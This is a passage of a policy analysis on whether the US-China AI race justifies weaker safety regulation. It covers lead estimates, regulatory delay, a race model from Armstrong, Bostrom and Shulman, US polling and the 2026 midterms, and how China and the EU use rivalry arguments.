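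Sacks put the lead at six to nine months then, but a year earlier he had put it at three to six (Alper, 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*). The White House clarified that he meant AI models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind (TrendForce, *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*). So by his own figures, the lead grew during a year in which California and New York passed laws requiring AI companies to disclose more about safety. This doesn't prove that the laws were harmless, since the lead might have grown faster without them. Sacks warned against too much regulation when he gave each estimate, and again in July 2026, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 topped a ranking of coding ability (Axios, 2026, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*). It isn't clear how long the lead would have to be before he would accept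 losing some of it to regulation.

Other people want a lead over China so that there is time for safety testing and regulation. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that when Chinese companies are level or close behind, American ones feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments hesitate to pass safety rules. It says a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies "critical breathing room". It also gives reasons to care who leads. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. When American government testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

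Anthropic doesn't ask for lighter oversight in return. It wants tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and help with exporting American AI. A month later Amodei proposed requiring outside experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. So one of the best-known advocates of an American lead thinks such a lead is compatible with much stricter rules than the United States has.

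Companies can't easily use a national lead on their own, however. Arbel and Tokson observe that the leading laboratories change places on the leaderboards every month or so. Even if the country is six months ahead, no single company can go that long without falling behind the others, so a rule that binds all of them may be the only way to use the time.

### How long does a lead last?

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, coined the term "regulation sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he describes it as a bet that the national security benefit of every extra month of speed outweighs any risk that oversight would remove in the near term. Governments that make this bet plan to win first and "tidy up later".

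Abiri thinks the wager makes sense only if three assumptions all hold. A burst of speed must produce a durable lead, oversight must slow developers down enough to matter, and getting there first must make the country safer on balance. (He calls the second one the "low drag" assumption, which is confusing, because it is the assumption that regulation causes a lot of drag.)

His main evidence against durable leads comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The best American model was rated 9.3% higher than the best Chinese model in January 2024, and 1.7% higher thirteen months later. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. Meanwhile, the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024,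 compared with $9.3 billion in China.

China did catch up a lot in that time, but the percentages are a poor measure of how much. Arena ratings work like chess ratings, where only the difference between two players matters. If the website added 1,000 points to every model's rating, no model's chance of winning a vote would change, but the 9.3% lead would become about 5%. The leading models had ratings of around 1,300 at the time, so Abiri's figures imply that users preferred the American answer about 65% of the time at first and 53% at the end. On MMLU, the best models were getting close to full marks, so their scores were bound to bunch together.

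The end date also suits Abiri's argument, because February 2025 came just after DeepSeek's R1, when the gap was unusually small. Chinese companies have not caught up since. In spring 2026 the Commerce Department put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026), though other measures give a smaller gap. The lead from each American advance lasts only months, but the United States has stayed ahead because its companies keep making new ones. Abiri's evidence is strong against the idea that one sprint will settle the contest, but weaker against Amodei, who asked only for a temporary advantage.

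A country has less reason to give up safety for a lead this fragile, but a shorter delay could also be enough to lose the lead. Going faster doesn't reliably make a lead longer, either. Arbel and Tokson point out that when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, competitors learned that the approach worked on a large scale and could then put their effort into it.

### What does oversight cost?

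Most of Abiri's evidence on this comes from other industries, especially polluting ones. He cites an analysis of 58 studies that found environmental rules tend to encourage innovation, and he credits California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles with the rise of Tesla.

This shows that strict rules needn't ruin an industry, but AI safety tests differ from emissions rules in two ways. California's rules gave carmakers a reason to develop a new product that people wanted to buy. A company that tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon may get nothing new to sell, although some customers will pay more for a model they can trust. The benefits of developing electric cars also took decades to arrive, while Sacks is worried about the next six months.

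His example from medicine is even less helpful to him. After Congress gave the FDA more money and fixed deadlines, its median time for reviewing a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. Abiri concludes that a well-run regulator can be quick. But 9.9 months is longer than the whole American lead in AI, on Sacks's estimate, so it supports his complaint about an FDA for AI rather well. (Amodei, who took aviation as his model, complains in the same essay that new drugs typically spend seven or eight years in the regulatory pipeline.)

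Some of the other comparisons are with slow regulation rather than no regulation. Britain's financial regulator lets selected firms try out new products under supervision, and those firms got authorisation 40% faster than under its usual procedure. That is a good reason to copy the scheme, but it doesn't show that the firms were quicker than they would have been with no regulator. Abiri also offers a survey of investors as early evidence from AI regulation, but the investors were talking about "digital assets", which usually means cryptocurrency. He concedes that rules can be costly, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most.

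The most relevant evidence comes from China, where companies have also had to wait for their own regulators. In 2023, regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while they carried out a compulsory security assessment. Once they had standardised the paperwork, most of the leading Chinese models passed within weeks. A new regulator can evidently cause a delay as long as the American lead, but the delay can become much shorter as the regulator gains experience.

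Amodei wants rules for AI, but he describes a less obvious problem with them. He says that when Anthropic gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, it will very likely spend 95% of the effort on requirements that hardly matter and leave some of the biggest risks off the list. A company can then rewrite its own policy, but a legislature may take years to change a law. This is an argument for narrow rules that a regulator can revise.

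Abiri therefore makes a good case that oversight doesn't have to be slow. Neither he nor his opponents give a figure for how many months of delay a particular AI safety rule would cause, and without one, nobody can use Sacks's claim that "every month counts" to decide which rules to drop.

### Is it safer to be first?

Abiri describes the sacrifice as accepting permanent risks for temporary benefits. If AI spreads as fast as he thinks, any dangerous ability an American company develops will soon be available to other countries and criminals. He expects the main dangers to be cyberattacks and disinformation at first, then help with biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody can control.

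Sacks has a reasonable reply. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*, he said "the real issue is not what the American labs do," because Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months. An American testing law can't make a Chinese company test its models. If dangerous models are coming regardless, it is better to have them first and prepare.

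But preparing can mean holding a model back. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before others had anything similar. Anthropic says the Firefox browser's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with the model's help than in all of 2025. Being first was useful, and so was the delay, because releasing the model to everyone on the first day would have given it to attackers at the same time as the people repairing the software.

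Hegseth's claim is harder to assess, because he compares two risks without saying how big either is. He may be right about a drone that sometimes misidentifies a target, if the alternative is losing a war. He is less likely to be right about a system that could escape human control, since it would endanger Americans even if they built it first.

A big lead might also provoke an attack. Werner (2024) points out in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that if Chinese leaders believed the winner would dominate them permanently, they might try to stop American AI by disrupting the production of advanced chips, or even by seizing Taiwan. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could disable China's nuclear weapons, because many of their control systems aren't connected to a network. If they are right, a lead big enough to frighten China might still not protect the United States from China's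 response.

### An illustration of the remaining lead

Five numbers are enough for a rough estimate of how much of a lead is lost to oversight. The numbers below are invented and only show how to combine them.

Remaining lead = L − (1 − c)(d + sT)

- L is the lead at the start, in months.
- d is a one-off delay, in months.
- s is the share by which oversight slows all later work.
- T is how long that slowdown goes on, in months.
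- c is the share of the lost time that the rival loses too, because it copies the leader.

Suppose the lead is 6 months, the one-off delay is 1 month and the slowdown goes on for 24 months.

| Slowdown (s) | Share the rival also loses (c) | Lead used up | Lead remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0 | 2.2 months | 3.8 months |
| 20% | 0 | 5.8 months | 0.2 months |
| 20% | 0.5 | 2.9 months | 3.1 months |

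People who favour speed can point to the second row, where a 20% slowdown over two years would use up 4.8 months of the six-month lead. They could also say that six months is too generous. If the lead is only three months, as some recent comparisons suggest, even a 5% slowdown would leave less than two months.

People who favour oversight can point out that most of the damage in that row comes from the continuing slowdown. A month's review of every new model counts as a one-off delay if the company keeps working on the next model in the meantime, because each release then comes a month later than it would have, but the delays don't add up. With no other slowdown, the United States would still have five months of its six-month lead. So a rule that holds up each release for a month could do much less harm to the lead than one that takes a fifth of every researcher's time.

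The third row shows how much depends on copying. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* compares the United States to a speedboat and China to a water skier behind it, who slows down when the boat does. In that picture c is 1, and oversight uses up none of the lead. If distillation explains only a little of China's progress, as some people who know the Chinese developers think, c is closer to 0. Nobody has measured c. It probably also falls as the gap closes, because a company that has caught up has nothing left to copy, so the leader can't count on a high c when the lead is nearly gone.

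A government can also increase the lead, L. Anthropic thinks that better chip controls and less distillation could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. With an 18-month lead, the United States would still be about a year ahead after the harshest slowdown in the table. So someone can consistently ask for both tougher export controls and compulsory testing.

The formula assumes progress is steady. If AI soon does most of the work of improving AI, losing a month early on could mean losing several months later, and the figures would be too optimistic. The formula also can't measure the value of a month's lead, which is the main point of dispute among people who disagree about the net security gain.

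### Why a close race can be more dangerous

The calculation so far leaves out how competitors react to one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of these reactions.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, wins. The winning AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

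A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity: a team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and a maximum called μ. When μ is high, skill matters a lot and a team gains relatively little by cutting corners.

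Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety. They do this for three cases, which differ in what the teams know. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

- 0% if neither team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself
- 33% if each team knows only its own skill
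- 42% if both teams know both levels of skill

More knowledge is worse here because it lets a team see when cutting safety would help it win. A team that knows nothing about the gap can't tell whether cutting safety will change the result, but the loss of safety is certain. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. If the leader can see that a rival is close, it knows how much safety it has to give up to stay in front. Its safety level then equals the gap in skill divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. A leader ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe.

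This supports Anthropic's claim that a comfortable lead makes safety easier. It also suggests that announcing that the race is close can make it more dangerous, even if the announcement is true. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for all the teams to know one another's skill than for each to know only its own. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can undermine the trust teams would need to reach an agreement.

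Lower enmity reduces the danger in every case. Lowering e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster in the third case from 42% to 23%. More teams usually increase the danger, and with five bitter rivals the chance would be 67%. The number of teams matters for AI because several American companies are racing one another as well as China.

In all three cases the most skilled team wins whether or not the teams cut corners. They cut corners because of one another, which makes a disaster more likely. If a rule made every team take full precautions, the same team would win and there would be no disaster.

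American law could do this for American companies, but it can't bind Chinese ones. In the model, a leader that has to be completely safe on its own can lose to a rival that is close, hostile and willing to take risks. So the model supports domestic rules for the race between American companies, but also some of Sacks's worry about the race with China.

The model is very simple, with one finish line and no government. Its percentages follow from its inputs and aren't estimates of how likely an AI disaster is. Arbel and Tokson would also object to the finish line, because they see AI as a continuing competition that nobody wins for good.

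### Which kinds of oversight does the argument reach?

The threat from a foreign rival is a very weak argument against disclosure. A company that has already tested its model can publish the results, and report serious accidents, without slowing its research much. It might have to leave out details that would help a rival or a hacker. Rules on guarding model weights cost money and slow some work, but they protect the lead, so anyone who fears China should want them.

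The argument about a foreign rival also has little bearing on many rules about how people use AI. A state can limit how employers use AI to reject job applicants, or what a chatbot may say to a child, without delaying the training of the next big model. Sacks worries about the number of such laws. "If we have 1,200 different AI laws in the states", he said, the country could lose the race (Fortune, 2026). But that is a reason to replace them with one national law, which could still be strict.

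Competition with China also gives little reason to free the government itself from checks. Engineers can keep working while a judge reviews an official's decision to withdraw a model, or while a congressional committee reads the rules for testing one.

Reviews before release are a harder case, because one as long as the FDA's could use up the whole lead. A company would also lose sales while its model was under review, and perhaps some customers to a Chinese competitor. But the government wouldn't necessarily have to wait. Under the voluntary framework of 2026, officials can see a model before most other people do, so they could use it during the review to find weaknesses in American networks.

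The same is true if a model fails its test and the government blocks it. Suppose the model gives useful instructions for making a biological weapon and a Chinese company is three months behind. Selling the American model now would give terrorists three extra months with it and wouldn't delay the Chinese model. The government would do better to use those months to tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

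The argument is strongest against a long halt to training by the United States alone, or against paperwork that slows all research year after year. Either would slow or stop American companies from learning how to build better models, while Chinese companies may carry on. Even then, people who accept the argument have to say how much of China's progress depends on copying and whether China would agree to slow down too.

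## Does the argument persuade voters and legislators?

The rivalry argument can weaken oversight only if people accept it. American voters mostly agree that their country should lead in AI, but in most polls they also want rules, even when the pollster warns that rules might make the country lose its lead.

### The lead on its own

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 people that RAND ran that spring and funded from its own income and donations. On a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest), 72% rated American leadership in AI at 6 or more, and 37% gave it a 10. When RAND asked how concerned they would be if China led, the answers were almost identical. RAND concluded that Americans see AI as a contest the country must win. That conclusion goes beyond what RAND asked, since a 6 is barely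 above the midpoint and RAND didn't mention what the country might have to give up to win.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. Some 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in developing AI, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too or not at all important. These results don't necessarily mean support has fallen since RAND's survey, which used a different scale. Republicans (54%) were more likely than Democrats (34%) to call leading extremely or very important, and people over 64 were more than twice as likely to do so as people under 30.

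Pew also asked which country was ahead. Only 12% said the United States, 36% said China, 18% said about equal, and a third weren't sure. Many Americans think China is doing better than David Sacks or Donald Trump says it is. If believing that China is close were enough to turn people against regulation, most Americans would oppose it by now.

Companies could draw on existing hostility to China. RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership, which suggests that the worry comes from their general view of China. In *The China Backlash*, Geyiktepe and Rodrik studied how Americans have written and talked about China over several decades. They found that Congress, the press and think tanks were already negative when presidents were still fairly positive, and that presidents later adopted a similar tone.

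### The lead or the rules

In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if that might hand the lead to China, according to Swartz in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. In the firm's March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, a majority likewise wanted stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive, and a majority also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China down. Since both were majorities of the same sample, at least some people wanted both.

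Other pollsters have posed the choice differently. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) gives the results of Gallup's work with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt helped found. TIME reported a June 2024 poll of 1,040 people by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for more caution. Napolitan News Service (2026) published a March survey of 1,000 registered voters by Scott Rasmussen. Public First, a research company unrelated to the American campaign group of the same name, asked a similar question.

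| Poll | The choice | Rules or caution | Speed or the lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vigers and Lall | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible | 80% | 9% |
| TIME | Use America's advantage to stop any country building powerful AI, or build it fast to outpace China | 50% | 23% |
| Napolitan News Service | Which is riskier: limited regulation, or strict rules that might let countries like China lead | 43% | 33% |
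| Public First | Responsible development even if countries like China take the lead, or staying at the frontier | 35% | 43% |

The last two results are nearly opposite. Rasmussen's question presents China's lead as something strict rules "might allow", while Public First asked people to accept it in exchange for responsible development. Rasmussen also asked about "letting companies develop AI programs" with little regulation, which prompts people to think of companies they may distrust, whereas "staying at the technological frontier" sounds like an achievement. The polls also had different samples and dates, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

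Gallup's 80% is the highest figure, but its question didn't name China. The sponsor, Schmidt's organisation, exists to help America compete with China, so its influence probably doesn't explain the result. People were also concerned about foreign threats. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 87% thought AI attacks by foreign governments were at least somewhat likely.

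The AI Policy Institute's wording leaned towards caution. In another question, the institute described the careful approach as one that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred that approach. This wording presents restraint as good for national security, so someone who fears China could easily choose it.

The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, sponsored a poll published in March 2026. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports that AI guardrails and copyright protection were both more popular than leading China in technology. However, the sponsor wants stronger copyright protection, and the poll didn't measure a trade-off because respondents could support all three.

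These results are consistent if most people want both a lead in AI and safety rules. A poll that asks about only one will find strong support for it, and a poll that forces a choice leaves out the answer many people would prefer. Wanting both is reasonable, since rules such as a requirement to publish safety test results would reduce the lead only slightly.

### The argument for data centres

The argument about competing with China seems to persuade voters least when the burden is local. Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026) reports a June survey for the news service The Center Square, in which 54% of voters said new data centres weren't worth the strain on electricity, water and infrastructure, while 29% said building more was important for national security and competing with China.

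In July 2026, the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, asked 1,017 registered voters to compare nine arguments for data centres in pairs. *Jobs Wins the Argument* reports that the argument about jobs won 65% of its pairings, while the three about national security came last. In an earlier test, the Rainey Center also found that economic arguments beat the one about China, but that the China argument "still carries real weight", so it can persuade some people even when it loses to an argument about jobs.

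### Choosing between whole policies

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg report a conjoint experiment they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary AI regulations. Each regulation put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. Lundgren and Tallberg varied these features at random so they could work out how much each one affected the choice.

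People chose safety-first regulations about 56% of the time and innovation-first ones about 44%, a 12-percentage-point gap that was roughly four times as big as the gap for either of the other features. The preference for safety was among the strongest in the United States, and weaker and not statistically significant in China. It also held for AI in warfare, where people might be expected to worry most about a rival. But nobody was told that safety could make their country lose a lead, so the experiment shows what people want before they hear the rivalry argument.

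### Does hearing about China change minds?

An ordinary poll can't show whether the argument persuades people, because it has no comparison group. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked people about AI policy before and after having them consider the threat of China leading the world in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose 14 points to 33%, while 50% still wanted limits. But the same people answered both times, and some may have guessed which answer the pollster wanted.

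The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early randomised test on Americans in 2018, and published it the next year in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, and the others read one of three short news articles:

- One said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a National Security Council official.
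- One warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- One gave the same warning, and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Zhang and Dafoe then asked people whether they agreed that the country should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. They also asked whether people agreed that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

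People weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). The article about staying ahead of China made little difference. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%.

This is some evidence that a China message doesn't change people's views much, but the control group had already read about an arms race with China, so the article had little to add. The Musk and Hawking articles gave the same warning and only one of them had an effect, so the result may have depended on the speaker, or on chance. Most importantly, Zhang and Dafoe asked about military spending and cooperation, and a person could want more of both without wanting to exempt companies from safety tests.

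No experiment since then appears to have tested whether a warning about China makes Americans less willing to regulate AI. In the closest study, *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) randomly reminded some Chinese internet users of either the AI competition with the United States or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies, especially men and people with degrees. Lee and colleagues think nationalism is the likely reason. So a message about rivalry can make people more willing to give up a protection, at least in a survey. But American sanctions are a concrete grievance for Chinese users, and Americans may react less strongly to a warning that China might get ahead.

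### What legislators say and how they vote

Members of Congress from both parties talk as if they accept the argument's premises. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that at a hearing in May 2025, Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in AI, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said, "we want to win against China." By January 2026, the phrase was so common that Republican congressman Blake Moore worried that "we just keep saying it" without asking what the strategy was.

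Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026), which includes Moore's complaint, shows legislators using the same premise to support different policies. Brett Guthrie, a Republican committee chairman, cited the race while backing a bill to let the president waive some environmental rules for mineral refineries. Andy Barr, another Republican, used it to argue for more coal, and Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, used it to argue for a ban on selling China the most advanced chips. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real but that people use the story to "unlock" policies that should be judged on their merits.

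Schiff and Schiff (2023) report the one large experiment on legislators in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. They randomly varied whether the email told a story, offered expert information or only described the think tank, and whether it was about technological competition or ethics. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, a man police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

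Offices that received a story were 34% more likely to click a link or sign up for a webinar than those that received only background, and expert information did nearly as well. Emails about competition did no better than emails about ethics. Schiff and Schiff report in a later summary, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), that this was true regardless of party. So mentioning China wasn't a uniquely good way to get legislators' attention. But these results don't show how legislators would vote, and an assistant may have been the one clicking.

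Actual votes are hard to interpret. The House passed its 2025 ban on state AI laws as part of a much larger bill, and Poynter (2025) reported that some representatives who had voted for the bill criticised the ban. The Senate's 99–1 vote to remove the ban is better evidence, because senators voted on it separately. The China argument wasn't enough to save the ban, but the margin exaggerates the opposition. Even Cruz, who supported the ban, voted to remove it once his side had lost.

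Legislators may also use the argument without being persuaded by it. Leung (2025) argues in *Firm Lobbying, Trade Rhetoric, and the Unraveling of the U.S.-China Free Trade* that some companies lobbied against free trade with China and that legislators then emphasised China's bad conduct to limit the backlash from voters. His evidence is about trade, but if the same happens with AI, legislators might agree to a company's request for other reasons and cite China when they explain the decision to voters.

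### The November 2026 midterms

Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants light regulation and one national rulebook, did badly in the midterm elections. Its largest spending on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) also reports losses in close House races in Montana and North Carolina.

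The network won many safe seats, but those wins are little evidence that it persuaded voters. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains how campaign groups improve their records by backing candidates who would have won anyway. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake boasted that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. It won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

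The losses aren't good evidence that voters rejected the argument about China, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and many Republicans lost for reasons unrelated to AI. Public First, a campaign network that wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic, backed candidates from both parties, and its Democrats won while its Republicans mostly lost. In one Florida district, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat a Republican backed by Public First. A candidate's party predicted the result better than the views of the group paying for the advertisements did. Groups that wanted more safety or less corporate power also outspent the industry's side, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million according to Gage's figures.

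Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in June. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The network may have helped defeat a candidate without changing what voters in the district wanted.

According to an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI didn't decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Voters may have considered AI and chosen the party they would have chosen anyway. The poll question also combined AI with data centres, which many people associate with their electricity bills.

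The local ballot measures are more direct evidence. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 of them, some months after the industry's allies said that opposing data centres helped China. Even this evidence is limited, because someone could want America to build more data centres but vote against one nearby.

### Whether the public is the audience that matters

Most voters wanted AI rules throughout 2025 and 2026, but Congress passed no comprehensive law. This doesn't mean the rivalry argument persuaded legislators, because a legislator could vote against a safety bill to avoid a hostile advertising campaign, whatever they believed about China. Until the midterms, many legislators feared what industry groups might spend against them, according to Hashim, who expects them to be less afraid now.

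The argument has succeeded most visibly with officials who don't need to win a vote. Alexandr Wang addressed his newspaper advertisement to the president, and Trump cited the American lead when he postponed his AI security order in May 2026. People in such positions may also be easier to persuade. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than other respondents. That group is much broader than the few people who decide AI policy, but it includes most of them.

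Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that requires testing of the most powerful models, which Trump would then have to sign or veto. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives, but overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The rivalry argument could therefore stop the bill by persuading Trump, even if it fails to persuade most voters and most of Congress.

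## Do China, Europe and AI safety advocates use the same argument?

Opponents of regulation in the United States point to a foreign rival, and so do other groups. China's leaders do it to make their own officials and companies comply. European politicians talked about competitiveness while they delayed parts of their AI law, and some of the people most worried about AI have cited China to argue for export controls.

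### Who persuades whom in China

In the United States, companies often use the rivalry argument to persuade the government, while in China the central government uses it to persuade companies. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, studied official Chinese statements and concluded that Beijing was turning AI into a security matter to mobilise local governments, businesses, intellectuals and the general public. Old anxieties about China's technology, tension with other great powers and the Communist Party's need to protect its rule made this easier.

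Even in a one-party state, the central government has reason to persuade local governments, which carry out much of China's national policy and have priorities of their own. Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, writes that the 2017 AI plan called on local governments to develop AI industries and build industrial parks, and that they put economic growth ahead of Beijing's concern with security and defence. Calling AI a security matter gives provincial officials a reason to follow Beijing's priorities instead.

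Security language helped to convince people in China, but Zeng thought it could also push the country towards an inward-looking nationalism that would damage its AI industry.

### Looser rules, tighter secrets

Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, describes how ChatGPT made Chinese leaders afraid of falling behind the United States and afraid for the Party's ideology and hold on power. Fear of falling behind gives a government a reason to loosen its rules, but fear of what a chatbot might tell people is a reason to tighten them. Beijing regulated generative AI to keep order at home while pushing its companies to catch up.

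Singer and Sheehan find that China tends to loosen its rules when its leaders feel behind and tighten them when they feel strong. In 2022, when Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, regulators required recommendation algorithms to promote "positive energy". After ChatGPT came out, they softened their draft rules on generative AI, put off a comprehensive AI law and gave the economic planning ministry more say. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese AI scholar, titled an analysis of this period "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", an argument an American lobbyist could also make.

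Fear of a rival led Beijing to loosen its rules, but not to give up the controls that protect the Party. Singer and Sheehan call even the softened requirements highly burdensome, and regulators kept checking how chatbots answered politically sensitive questions.

Rivalry has also led China to tighten control over the people who build AI. After DeepSeek's success in 2025, provincial officials reportedly began screening the company's potential investors and told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly surrendered their passports because they knew things that could count as state secrets, and the government told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Singer and Sheehan attribute some of the new controls to a return of confidence, so foreign threat is only part of the explanation.

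Bartley argues that American export bans also shifted power within the Chinese state toward Beijing. When subsidies from industry and local governments couldn't make up for the missing chips, central planners took over more of the coordination. Provinces had less room to set their own policies, and companies came under more pressure to follow the Party. The dates fit this argument only loosely, because the two planning documents Bartley cites came out in July 2021 and August 2022, before the main chip controls. China was also far from its target of making 70% of its chips by 2025 (it made an estimated 30% in 2024), which gave Beijing a reason to step in even without the bans.

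In the summer of 2025, the Chinese government summoned Nvidia to explain an alleged security risk in its chips, which the company denied. UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, argues that the truth of the claim mattered less than the signal it sent, because the accusation put pressure on Washington in negotiations and supported the move to Chinese chips. Nvidia had to answer a charge that outsiders couldn't assess, and Anthropic was in a similar position in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted its models and gave few details.

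Chinese scholars also make proposals similar to American ones. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di calls for China to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure early in the competition so that as many countries as possible adopt Chinese AI. Trump's AI Action Plan has the same goal for American AI.

### "Containment" in the state media

The Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Communist Party, ran two articles on the American slowdown dispute of September 2026. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) quoted an expert who said that containing China is taking up American attention while safety is "in danger of being pushed aside". Two days later, in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reported that the executives who wanted to slow down and the officials who refused shared the goal of containing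 China.

These articles are examples of the rivalry argument, and they are very poor evidence of American motives. The four experts they quote all agree with one another and show no inside knowledge of American decisions. Qi treats both support for a slowdown and opposition to it as containment, so it is hard to think of an American position that would have counted against the claim. Part of the charge is true, since Dario Amodei did ask for tighter chip controls, but anyone can confirm that from his essay without these articles.

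The Global Times gives readers who believe it a reason to dismiss a safety proposal because of who made it. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project gave Americans the same kind of reason when he linked calls for regulation to Chinese propaganda. Chen also presents China's regulation as keeping pace with the technology and mentions no shortcomings.

### Europe's delay

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting CVs, marking exams and assessing loan applications. They were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 (Euronews, 2025) as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus.

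The European Commission gave competition as one reason for simplifying the EU's AI rules. Its May 2026 statement, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, describes the change as part of an agenda "to boost Europe's competitiveness". *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) connects this language with Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, whose report on competitiveness warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China.

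The European Parliament and Europe's standards bodies give another reason for the delay. The AI Act sets out what a company must achieve, and technical standards explain how to do it. The European Parliament's (2026) summary of the vote says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are in place, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says much the same. A company that sells CV-sorting software would have needed those standards even if China and the United States had no AI industry.

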